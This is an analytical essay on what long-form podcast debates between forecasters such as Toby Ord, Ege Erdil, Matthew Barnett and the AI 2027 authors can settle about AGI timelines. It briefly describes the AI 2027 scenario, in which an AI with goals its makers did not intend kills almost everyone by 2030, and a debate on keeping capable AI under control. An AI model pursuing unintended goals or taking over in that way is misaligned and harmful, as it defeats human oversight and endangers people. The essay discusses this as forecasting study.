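# What long-form interview debates can and cannot settle about AGI timelines

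## What is being disputed, and in which kinds of conversation?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Prominent forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, with dates ranging from the next year or two to the 2040s. A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The most detailed timelines give a probability for every year, but the public mostly hears a single date.

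Much of the argument over these dates takes place in long-form interview debates, in which a host, a rival or a colleague presses a forecaster for reasons. The debates last an hour or more, sometimes up to four, and podcasts publish most of them, usually with a transcript.

AGI has no precise boundary, so people can disagree about whether it has arrived. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers far below can see the cloud and sensibly plan for it, but once the mist starts to thicken around them, they cannot agree on when they entered it. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading AI systems already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but grants that this is debatable. He therefore forecasts the arrival of "transformative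 AI" instead, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims diverged from ours and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose that milestone because it is roughly the deadline for preparing.

### Why a median needs its spread

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his probability, runs from about three years to a hundred years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

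A second forecaster might also say 2038, but with an 80% interval from 2035 to 2042. On a podcast the two would seem to agree. Yet the second forecaster would tell a government that it can treat the next five years as ordinary, while Ord would tell it to prepare for a one-in-five chance that they are not. The median also doesn't show how lopsided Ord's distribution is. His interval starts about nine years before 2038 and ends nearly ninety years after it. Placing each part of his probability at the earliest year his percentiles allow gives an average date of 2042, so the real average must be later.

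Ord thinks listeners make this worse. He writes that almost everyone who is told "four years" would understand something like three to five, and that most people treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. On his own numbers, one speaker can be right that AI could transform the world within a few years while another is right that ten or twenty years is more likely.

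He advises holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Experts from several fields still disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others see less clearly. The forecasters' own ranges are wide too. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put a 10% chance in March 2026 on a wait of more than 25 years.

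The host Rob Wiblin raised a good objection to relying on those ranges in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast episode from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He pointed out that Kokotajlo's team had spent far more time modelling fast routes to AGI than slow ones, so the late years in their range might be little more than an allowance for being wrong. He also could not tell whether a date after 2050 meant that the technology was hard or that a war had intervened. Ord doubted that war explained much of those late dates, but he had no real answer to the first objection. A wide range is informative only if the forecaster can say what would be happening in its late years.

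### Four formats

In the simplest format, a host challenges a single guest, as Wiblin did with Ord in a conversation lasting two and three-quarter hours. When Ord explained why AGI might not come before 2040, Wiblin replied that he could accept the argument up to about 2035 but found it hard to believe beyond that, because by 2040 the industry would have at least 10,000 times as much computing power. Ord answered that much of the recent growth had come from companies spending more and chip factories switching to AI, and that neither can go on for long. In this format the host is the guest's only critic, so nobody raises the objections that the host doesn't think of.

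When there is a second guest, he can act as a critic with a forecast of his own to defend. In Bankless' seventy-minute *AI DEBATE* (2025), Kokotajlo debated the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan under a title that opposed runaway superintelligence to "normal technology". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel expected a debate but reported that they agreed on a lot more than he had thought they would. With two guests, the host needs to argue less but still decides which disagreement to pursue.

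Colleagues sometimes record an argument without a host, as Erdil and Matthew Barnett did for the research group Epoch AI. Erdil expected to wait about three times as long as Barnett, and Barnett estimated a similar ratio between himself and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ratios like these are a handy way to compare forecasts, and they may come more easily to two people who already know each other's numbers. But two colleagues might not ask the questions an outsider would.

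The last format is a staged debate before an audience. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, wrote up a 90-minute debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving at a conference in August 2026. Their subject was how to keep very capable AI under control, not when it will arrive. Yudkowsky opened by promising to resolve all their disagreements within the hour, and the audience laughed. Before discussing anything in depth, the two took turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener held a hand high or low to show how strongly he disagreed. This method would carry over to debates about timelines.

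### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people who name different dates may be disagreeing about any of four things:

1. what the words mean;
2. what today's systems can do;
3. how trends and causes will run from here;
4. how much weight to give precedent.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen mistakes that Ord sees people make about timelines. Ten of them fall under the first three headings, and one is that people use the same words to forecast very different things.

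Disagreements about words are common and often easy to resolve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu said he was a little more bullish than Erdil about an AI that could step into any remote job, though that depended on whether the AI had to do most things or "literally everything". Erdil said literally everything, which settled the definition within seconds. They still disagreed about the timing, and Besiroglu told the host to take about five years, or a fifth, off Erdil's forecast.

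Without that kind of exchange, the numbers are hard to compare. Rodriguez and Cox report, in their summary of an August 2026 interview, that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028. Patel once gave 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. Ord's 2038 is for AI that could take over the world. A listener who takes these dates as answers to the same question will think the speakers disagree more than they do.

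Two more of the mistakes Ord describes concern words. Some people forecast when we *could* build such a system, others when we *will*, and a treaty banning it would push the two dates apart. Wiblin said he cares about the first because people must have decided what to do by then. The distinction matters for interpreting Christiano's forecast in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave no median, but he gave a 1 in 3 chance that within a year we could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, provided that nobody slows down. Ord also separates intelligence from capability. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would still be applying for entry-level jobs, because it would never have run a company or lived through a business cycle.

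The second kind of disagreement, over what today's systems can do, can persist even though the systems are available to examine, because people look at different work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to a reader who used AI in his job every day and wrote that Patel's account was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel largely accepted the observation, and had himself argued for a year and a half that the models' weak ability to learn limits their usefulness. But his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 rests on AI speeding up AI research, which the reader's experience did not directly address.

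The evidence is uneven. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reported in July that the best models often completed well-specified software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Meanwhile, an AI managing a café in Stockholm had run its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. Wiblin knew of no test that could show whether the gap between performance on clean and messy tasks was closing. A speaker who relies on the software results and one who relies on the café can both be right about what they have seen. Ord's warning against trusting how impressive models seem on the surface also applies here.

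Six of the mistakes Ord identifies concern trends and causes. People assume that AI research is just programming, or that it is just small improvements repeated. They treat the current benchmark as the last one, extrapolate trends that have no clear finish line, expect spending and computing power to keep growing at the same rate, and assume that all the abilities will arrive together. His point about finish lines is the strongest. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Even if that trend continues perfectly, nobody can read a year for AGI off the graph, because nobody knows what task length amounts to AGI.

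That is correct, but it explains less of the uncertainty than it seems to. Wiblin says the measured length was doubling every four months. A 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour working year differ by a factor of 50, or between five and six doublings, so choosing one finish line over the other shifts the forecast by not quite two years. Not knowing where the finish line is cannot by itself spread a forecast over decades. A forecaster with a range that wide must doubt that the trend will last or that tasks of this sort measure the right thing, and Ord doubts both.

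Wiblin names four questions that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. How wide a range of skills does an AI need before it can improve itself without help? Are some crucial abilities, such as original insight or learning from few examples, missing from current models and hard to train? Does training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as coding, also improve performance on tasks where they can't? And if AI did automate AI research, would a shortage of computing power keep the speed-up small? Forecasters call a question a *crux* if its answer would change a person's view on the main dispute.

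Precedent is the fourth kind. None of Ord's fourteen mistakes is directly about it, though he argues from precedent himself. He notes that people once thought a machine that could master chess would be able to do everything else, and later thought the same of fluent language, but each time more remained to be done. Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from the same decades, because people have repeatedly announced that the current approach to AI was about to hit a wall, and it has not. Both records are accurate, and a new model that overcomes another obstacle and reveals another gap would add an example to each.

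The audience for a forecast can make the remaining four mistakes Ord describes: keeping the date but ignoring the error bars, dismissing experts who dissent, treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing the plan they would least regret instead of the one likely to do the most good.

### Four senses of "settle"

Some debates are not meant to settle anything. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) describes challenging Pinker, a psychologist, to a public debate. Pinker declined because in-person debates seem confrontational and are not a way to find the truth. Alexander agreed, and said he had proposed one not to find the truth but to answer Pinker's public writing on AI, which he thought dishonourable. Someone who claims that a conversation settled a question about timelines may mean one of four things.

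1. *It made a claim clear.* The test is whether an outsider could later say if the claim came true. Restating a claim so that it passes is called operationalising it. Besiroglu and Erdil made a start when they agreed on "literally everything", though someone would still have to decide what counts as a remote job.

2. *It found the crux.* Here the speakers may leave as far apart as they arrived, but they know why. Wiblin's four questions are candidates. To find out whether one of them is a crux for a particular forecaster, a host has to ask what date the forecaster would give if the answer went the other way. If the date would not move, the question is only a topic.

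3. *It changed the speakers' minds.* This is harder to observe than it sounds, because events change minds too. Wiblin's own timeline shortened by about a year in the first half of 2026, and he credits useful AI agents, soaring revenue and faster research at Anthropic, not anybody's argument. When two forecasters agree more in a second recording than in the first, someone has to work out how much of that the conversation did. They may also have converged on something false.

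4. *It moved listeners towards the truth.* A survey can show that listeners moved. Whether they moved in the right direction depends on a date that nobody yet knows, and even a forecast that comes due soon may help very little. Take Christiano's 1 in 3 for the year from November 2026, and treat his milestone and Ord's as the same. Ord's figures leave at most a 10% chance for that year. Suppose a listener trusts the two men equally, nobody slows down, and the year passes without such a system. The listener should then move from even odds to between 57% and 60% in Ord's favour, since Christiano himself thought that outcome twice as likely as not.

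## What does hours of questioning bring out that a paper leaves unsaid?

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett questioned each other about their timelines for about four hours on Epoch AI's podcast. That month Epoch also published a formal model of how AI might automate the economy. Both men had worked on it, and Erdil was its first author, so readers can compare what the two said under questioning with what they published.

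### Choosing something to forecast

Erdil suggested forecasting when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, rather than when AGI would arrive. His median was about 35 years away. He guessed that Barnett's would be 15 or 20 years, but Barnett said it was between 10 and 15. Erdil was off by about five years even though the two had worked together and taken part in the same internal forecasting exercises.

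An outsider could almost score this forecast, because governments publish growth figures. But Erdil said "maybe US GDP growth, maybe global", and they never chose between the two. The 5% threshold is also lower than it sounds, since the US economy grew faster than that in each year from 1964 to 1966. Barnett later said that they were discussing something completely unprecedented, which fits the 30% growth that Epoch's researchers had often written about but not 5%.

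Barnett brought up the threshold of 30% annual growth himself, then explained why his median for it was almost misleading. Even if somebody built an AI that was as good as humans at everything and cheap to run, he would be only 70% to 80% sure that such growth would follow. He therefore gave a median of 20 years or slightly more for the growth, but 10 to 15 years, or even less, for the AI.

That gap comes from his doubt about the economics. If he is 75% confident that the AI would bring 30% growth, and the growth would come as soon as the AI did, the chance of that growth by any given year is three quarters of the chance that the AI exists by then. His median year for growth is therefore the year by which he gives the AI a 67% chance of existing, since three quarters of 67% is about 50%. The gap would remain even if every business adopted the AI overnight.

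Erdil also gave two dates, about 30 years away for an AI that could do any remote job and about 35 for rapid growth. Barnett's milestone was looser, covering whatever abilities would be enough for that growth. Even so, most of the gap between them remained after they set the economics aside. Erdil therefore expects the technology itself to come late, in addition to any delay in companies using it.

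Erdil sounded much less sceptical on a third measure, which was when AI would have as much economic impact as the internet had had by 2020. He thought this plausible by 2030 and well over 50% likely within ten years. Barnett asked whether that would already require growth above 5%. Erdil said no, because by 2030 the economy might be 5% larger than it would have been without AI, which is about one percentage point of growth a year. He contrasted this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate of 0.5% or 0.6% over ten years. Erdil therefore expected about ten times the effect that Acemoglu did, in half the time, although his 35-year timeline was the longest at Epoch and would have made him seem a sceptic to anyone who heard only that number.

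### Is agency improving as fast as mathematics?

Barnett then asked why the technology should take decades. Erdil replied that the most valuable abilities, which he called agency and common sense, were improving slowly. By these he meant carrying out a plan, noticing when it has gone wrong, and doing simple things competently. In five years, models had gone from being worse at competitive programming than almost any human programmer to being among the best in the world, but he saw no comparable trend in agency.

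His favourite example was Pokémon. Anthropic's model Claude took about 72 hours to leave an early cave, although it had read the walkthroughs and could have told a stuck player what to do. He said that when something unexpected happened in a game, models often concluded that the game was broken. Barnett offered evidence against his own side. He had been trying to get OpenAI's Operator, an AI that uses a web browser, to do routine tasks, but it kept rereading the same page or failing to find the button for the next one.

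Erdil also described puzzles that Colin Fraser, a critic of language models, had given to the models. In one, a password is in one of 16 numbered files and the rest are empty. If the model finds a file empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. Each command costs a dollar. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too, but the models opened files at random. In another puzzle, the password is in one of ten files, chosen at random, and finding it pays $3. Opening files until the password turns up costs $5.50 on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models usually did.

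Barnett expected models to solve this whole class of problem within a few years, while Erdil expected it to take longer. This was the most testable disagreement in the recording, but neither named a year or a test.

Barnett was optimistic mainly because AI had already mastered game-playing in the late 2010s and natural language in the early 2020s, and was mastering mathematics and reasoning at the time of the interview. If only three or four such domains were left, they might take 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that the first three had taken about nine orders of magnitude of growth in computing, a factor of a billion. Only a little more than three orders of magnitude were available before the end of the decade, after which growth would slow. At the same rate, that would be enough for one more domain, and he doubted that it would be agency. Barnett accepted this as "a very good point".

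Some of the most useful numbers came from short follow-up questions. Erdil said there was a 20% or 25% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade if the "compute-centric" view was right, meaning that ability depends mainly on the amount of computation. Barnett first took this as Erdil's overall forecast. When Erdil corrected him, Barnett asked how much lower the overall figure was, and Erdil said maybe 15%. Erdil never said so outright, but if the chance is 25% when the view is right and 15% overall, he can be at most 60% confident in the view. His confidence would be 60% if the chance were zero when the view is wrong, and lower if that chance were above zero.

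The 15% also shows how his forecast is spread over time. He agreed that the next five years were the most likely five-year period, because computing would be growing fastest then. If being on a par with the brain is roughly the same milestone as doing any remote job, his forecast works out to about 3% a year to 2030 and only about 1.4% a year for the following 25 years.

Barnett thought the biggest crux was transfer, or how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. He accepted nearly all of Erdil's examples of failures but expected developers to fix them, because progress had been so fast. When Erdil asked how he extrapolated that, Barnett said, "I agree, it's difficult. It relies heavily on intuition."

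Erdil did not have a trend to extrapolate either. He fell back on a rough guess about how much useful computation evolution might have done, which leaves a lot of probability on very late dates. He told Barnett that a fast and clear improvement on a test of agency he trusted would change his mind, and that models suddenly playing Pokémon well might too, especially if they had no walkthrough for the game. That would move him more than the AI companies' revenue had. But Barnett didn't ask how far it would move him, and without that number nobody can tell how much of the gap agency explains.

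Events have since tested the weaker half of this condition. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, but extra software gave it information about the game's map, and walkthroughs for the game are all over the internet. In July 2026 AI was still much better at well-specified software tasks than at running a café.

Barnett suggested another possible explanation for the gap, that he and Erdil had started from different priors and updated in the same way. Erdil said that before he studied AI, he might have expected 30% growth in about 200 years. Barnett's early guess was the late 21st century, or roughly 75 years. The ratio between those guesses is about 2.7, and in 2025 the ratio between their medians for 5% growth was between 2.3 and 3.5. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ, but it suggests that years of evidence had shortened both timelines by a similar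 factor, leaving the ratio between them about the same. Erdil later said that he generally expects things to be slower and to involve more factors that nobody has modelled. If different priors are the real source of the disagreement, agreeing about agency might not bring their timelines closer together.

### Does the chess argument work?

Erdil's strongest argument for pessimism about agency came from Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find hard, such as calculation and chess, are easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for them. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have had almost no time to evolve an ability for chess.

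Erdil added a test for which abilities evolution has optimised, which he thought followed from Moravec's framework although Moravec hadn't stated it. If people vary little in an ability, evolution has probably optimised it, and it will be harder for AI to match. Chess ability varies enormously. Taking a machine from an ordinary club player's rating of about 1200 to a world champion's of about 2800 took a roughly 100,000-fold gain from extra computing and better software. Nothing that evolution has clearly optimised varies so much. For example, nobody needs 100,000 times as much food as anyone else. So evolution never optimised people for chess, and it makes sense that machines mastered it early. Nearly everyone is about equally good at using a fork, assembling furniture and carrying out an everyday plan, so these should be hard for AI.

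The comparison with food mixes two kinds of measurement. The factor of 100,000 is how much more computing a machine needs to play at the higher level, whereas food is something people consume. In chess, going from 1200 to 2800 means gaining about 320 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing, so each extra point takes a lot more of it. In the same conversation, Erdil thought that weather forecasters probably need ten times as much computing to predict one more day ahead. By his chess method, a forecaster who could predict one day further than a colleague would be ten times better. A large ratio may show only that extra computing improves performance very little in that activity. A fair comparison would require measuring how much computing separates a clumsy furniture assembler from a good one, and Erdil offered no such figure.

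Differences in practice might also explain why people vary more in some skills than in others. A world champion has spent tens of thousands of hours on chess and a club player far fewer, while almost everyone practises with a fork several times a day. Most adults also drive about equally well, even though evolution cannot have optimised driving.

Language is the hardest case for the argument. Nearly everyone can hold a fluent conversation and few people can do competition mathematics, so on Erdil's rule AI should have mastered the mathematics first. By Barnett's chronology, which Erdil did not dispute, language came first. Erdil said that his rule was only a tendency and had counterexamples, but language is a large one.

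A plausible explanation for models' limited agency is that the internet contains an enormous amount of written language but very little detailed data of anyone carrying out a plan step by step. Erdil partly accepted this. He thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (fragments of text) recording models carrying out plans could easily be enough to transform existing models. If so, the main obstacle is missing data, and the question is how much it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested recording people at work until models were competent enough to improve by trial and error. Erdil called this probably the most promising way he could see, but said the cost was very hard to estimate.

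The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that progress in mathematics shows less about agency than it seems to. People admire mathematical ability because it is rare, but that doesn't make it a good guide to what will be hard for AI or what the economy needs. Employers can test programmers with puzzles because people who solve them well also tend to do the job well, whereas an AI can solve the puzzles without being able to do the job. This gives forecasters a reason to discount some of the evidence, but it doesn't help them choose between a timeline of 10 years and one of 30.

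### What the formal model contains

In *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues describe a simulation that anyone can run online. Users set the main assumptions. The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. Companies invest in chips and research, which increases "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better software. As effective compute increases, AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and the economy grows, which provides more money to invest.

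The central assumption is a rule linking compute to automation. At the start, AI can do 10% of tasks. Once compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share, about 15 percentage points on the default settings, until AI can do them all. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

Giving an AI more time to think can make up for some of its training. At the default settings of the paper's model, the extra time can replace a factor of 10^2.5 in training, so the largest training run has to reach 10^34 effective FLOP. That is about 200 million times (8.3 orders of magnitude) the size of the largest run at the model's starting point. In the conversation, Erdil counted one new domain for every three orders of magnitude. If he was counting compute as the paper does, which is uncertain, the defaults imply fewer than three more domains before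 AI can do everything. That is close to Barnett's view and well short of the many missing abilities Erdil expected.

The table shows where the main judgments in the conversation appear in the model.

| Judgment in the conversation | Place in the model |
|---|---|
| How much computation full automation needs | Parameter: 10^33 to 10^41 effective FLOP, default 10^36.5 |
| How soon partial automation begins | Parameter: the "FLOP gap", default 0.55 of the distance still to go |
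| How far undone tasks hold back the rest | Parameter: the substitution parameter, −5 to −0.2, default −0.65 |
| How quickly extra research stops paying off | Parameter: returns to software research spending, default 0.14 |
| When growth follows from automation | Calculated from the other settings |
| Whether ability really depends on compute | Assumed |
| Whether agency lags behind mathematics | Missing: tasks differ only in complexity |
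| Whether developers can get data on carrying out plans | Missing |

Some of Erdil's most colourful arguments correspond to parameters in the model. He said that Napoleon may have been worth 40,000 extra soldiers to the French army, but that ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000. He meant that adding brilliant AI researchers would soon achieve little, because they would be waiting for experiments. In the model, the rate of software progress is proportional to research spending raised to the power of 0.14, so ten times the spending makes progress only 38% faster.

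He also said that automating mathematics would do little for the economy, since mathematics is one input among hundreds. The size of the effect depends on the substitution parameter. In the paper's example, with the parameter at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises output by only 2.25 times. The same formula at the default setting implies that unlimited labour on one task in a hundred would add about 1.6%, not counting the gain from workers moving to other tasks.

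Someone using the model can change 0.14 to 0.5 and see what happens, while someone listening to the conversation can only decide whether the Napoleon story is convincing. The model's assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. For example, the same compute cannot train an AI system and run it at the same time. Readers can also find mistakes that would be easy to miss in four hours of talk. The table of software settings gives a default limit on software efficiency of 10^4, but the text that justifies the number gives 10^5.

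The paper, however, barely addresses the crux. Its automation rule assumes the steady link between compute and ability that Erdil said he could not see for agency. He was at most 60% confident in the compute-centric view, but the model assumes it. An optional setting lets the imaginary planner who makes the investment decisions suspect that automation will stall, but the planner is wrong in every run, because Epoch's researchers wanted to study the economic effects of reaching AGI and so assumed that it would arrive.

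*GATE* has a long section on its limitations, which acknowledges that leaving data out of the model could make automation look too fast. It also explains that separating physical from mental tasks would be highly speculative, because nobody has good measurements. This lack of measurements is probably the main reason the two formats differ. A formal model needs a number for everything it includes, so researchers tend to leave out whatever they cannot measure. In conversation, Erdil could make agency the centre of his case without measuring it.

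A paper with several authors can also hide their disagreements. Barnett helped to set the parameters, and he and Erdil put their names to the same default values although their timelines differed by a factor of two or three. With the default inference settings, the low end of the paper's range for the computation needed corresponds to a training run of about 10^30.5 effective FLOP, close to the 10^30 that Erdil expected by the end of the decade. In the conversation, he said how likely he thought such a run was to be enough.

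The published appendix contains a drafting note left in by mistake. According to the note, Erdil had explained in a conversation why the model needed a different solution method from the one economists normally use, and adding some of that discussion "might be nice, but it is not essential".

### Why follow-up questions work

An author decides which objections to answer. Erdil complained about this near the end of the recording. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times and wants to argue that it came up heads more often than tails will have about 500 heads to cite, even if tails came up more often. He said that people who write books and blog posts look for the examples that best illustrate their thesis, when they should look for the ones that fit it worst.

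An interview guest has less choice than a writer about which claims to make. Erdil might never have written that his chance of human-level AI by 2030 was 15%, because his argument didn't require it, but Barnett asked, and refusing would have been awkward. Interviewers also tend to question a claim soon after hearing it, before the speaker has had time to prepare a defence. But the answer may be a guess. Erdil took only a moment to give his 15%, whereas the paper explains where most of its numbers came from.

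In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. They had 16 Yale graduate students rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 devices and mechanisms, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of some of these and answered questions that tested real understanding, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it again in other groups, including 33 undergraduates. Over 12 studies, the illusion was much stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures such as baking biscuits, or the plots of films.

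Forecasts are more like political opinions than like knowledge of how a zip works, since people defend them in public. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and colleagues asked 198 Americans what they thought of policies such as a carbon-trading scheme and a flat tax, and how well they understood them. After explaining step by step how a policy would work, people rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. In a second experiment, some participants gave reasons for their position instead, and their views did not become more moderate. In a third, people who had explained how a policy would work were less willing to give a small bonus to a group campaigning for their side.

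The part about changing positions has not held up well. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again said they understood less after explaining a mechanism, but their positions did not become more moderate. So asking people how something works does seem to make them less confident that they understand it, but it probably won't change their minds.

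Barnett's exchange with Erdil followed the same pattern. When asked how he extrapolated from past progress, he admitted relying on intuition but kept his forecast of 10 to 15 years. One exchange proves little, and no one has run these experiments on professional forecasters. Still, the experiments suggest that a host should ask "how would that happen?" before "why do you think so?", and should not expect the forecast to change.

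In *Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton, Budge and colleagues found that explaining one thing could lower people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. A forecaster who has just failed to explain how AI will learn to plan may sound less certain about chip production too, even if he knows a great deal about it. This suggests caution in judging a guest who becomes less sure.

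All of this depends on someone being present who disagrees. In the second half of the recording, Erdil and Barnett hardly questioned each other's dates. They talked about why wars start, how values change and what economists get wrong, and mostly agreed. They also criticised people who expect AI to kill everyone, but nobody who held that view was there to answer when Erdil said he had never seen such people try to explain their bad predictions.

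## Can an interviewer pin down a vague forecast, and what is a concession worth?

Erdil and Barnett gave each other numbers freely. More often, a host interviews a guest who has already published a forecast, and the host has to find out what kind of claim it is before challenging it. That can be hard even when the forecast looks precise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027. The AI then improves itself so fast that within about a year it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, which is the team's definition of superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, and in the one the team thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

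### Likeliest, median or merely plausible?

In August 2026 AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, published *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with one of the scenario's authors. About two minutes in, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether readers should take the scenario as the most likely outcome, the median or just something the team found plausible, and in which respects.

Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. The date, he said, was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, which had moved later by publication. Everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year. On the big questions, such as whether the AI would have goals its makers didn't want and how far governments would get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in details, many of which were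 improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.

Dramatic events caused a different problem. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome for the month will never include such an event, even though there is about a two-thirds chance of at least one in three years. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such events.

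Filan summarised all this and asked if that was fair. Lifland said it was pretty much right, but that people could debate whether the team's "most likely" date meant the median or the mode, which is the single most likely year. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks that every year from 2027 has a 15% chance of bringing AGI if it hasn't arrived already. Then 2027 is the most likely year, because 2028 gets only 15% of the remaining 85%. But the forecaster is still 85% sure that AGI won't arrive in 2027, and the median is 2031.

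That invented forecaster is close to Lifland, whose own median around the time of publication was about 2031. The scenario's introduction called it both a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", so readers could easily misjudge how confident the team was. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Careful readers therefore learned little about the date from Filan's question that they could not already have read, but they did learn how to treat the rest of the story.

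It also led Lifland to explain why the date had not changed. He said they made few changes because moving the fastest part of the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. The year in the title was therefore partly left over from an earlier stage of the project.

The end of 2027 is a poor test of the scenario, because the team itself thought superintelligence would probably not arrive by then. The pace of progress is a better test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. If that continued, fully automated coding would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data suggested 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both sets of dates leave out the slower growth in computing power and staff that Lifland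 and Kokotajlo expected, as well as any acceleration from AI doing the research.

Even this exercise involved judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category in February, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. They graded their own work, though they preferred the less flattering figure.

### Why 2027 and not 2053?

The team's forecast relied heavily on METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete. Lifland expects that length to become infinite eventually, because he thinks AI will at some point be better than the best humans at tasks of any length. That requires each doubling to need less extra computing and software progress than the one before. Filan's later, harder question was what made 2027 a reasonable year for this to happen, as opposed to 2053.

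Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. He had relied mostly on intuition to set the rate at which doublings get easier. He reasoned that someone who can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires learning many. He wrote down how hard he thought various jumps would be before seeing what rate those estimates implied, then chose the rate that fitted them best. He also gave a little weight to how well the curve matched past data.

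A lot depends on that setting. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, as recent ones have, and the resources going into AI keep growing steadily. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings will fit into 40 months. If each takes 99% as long, they will need 400 months, or about 33 years. Both curves get steeper, and they would be hard to tell apart on a graph during the first year.

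The team's original model gave 45% to curves of this kind, 45% to a steady exponential and 10% to something slower. Lifland had suspected that progress would speed up, but he wasn't sure the data supported it, and other people disagreed. In the later model he gave 90% to a speed-up, with a wide range for how strong it would be. Filan's question, "why not 2053?", was effective because it named a rival date to 2027. He learned which number separates the two dates, and that it came mostly from intuition. If he had only asked whether Lifland was confident about 2027, he would probably have heard about uncertainty in general.

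### Writing tests for 2027

A forecast can be clear and correct without answering the question the host cared about. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel reminded Dario Amodei that three years earlier, Amodei had predicted systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Nobody had asked in 2023 whether such a system would also be able to do large parts of white-collar work. Patel had assumed it would, so he felt "unsatisfied" even though he agreed that the prediction had come true.

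So Patel tried again with a job he knew well. His human video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, so he asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a person who had done the same. Amodei talked about how well models use computers, how much text they can take in at once, and his own company's engineers. After about a quarter of an hour, and a direct request for a year, he gave one to three years at roughly even odds, a forecast Patel can check himself because he knows the job.

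Patel's November 2026 episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil closed with predictions for 2027, which Patel summarised in two sentences. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. An outsider would struggle to score these predictions from the summary alone, although they sound much more definite than a date for AGI.

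Some games on Steam have no ending, so nobody can beat them. An action game doesn't pause while a model thinks, so it matters whether the AI has to play in real time. It also matters whether developers can build aids for a game, like the map software Gemini had for Pokémon. And no practical test could confirm that an AI can beat "any" game, though a single failure would refute it. If an AI finished every game in a random sample of 100, we could say with 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 3% of the rest.

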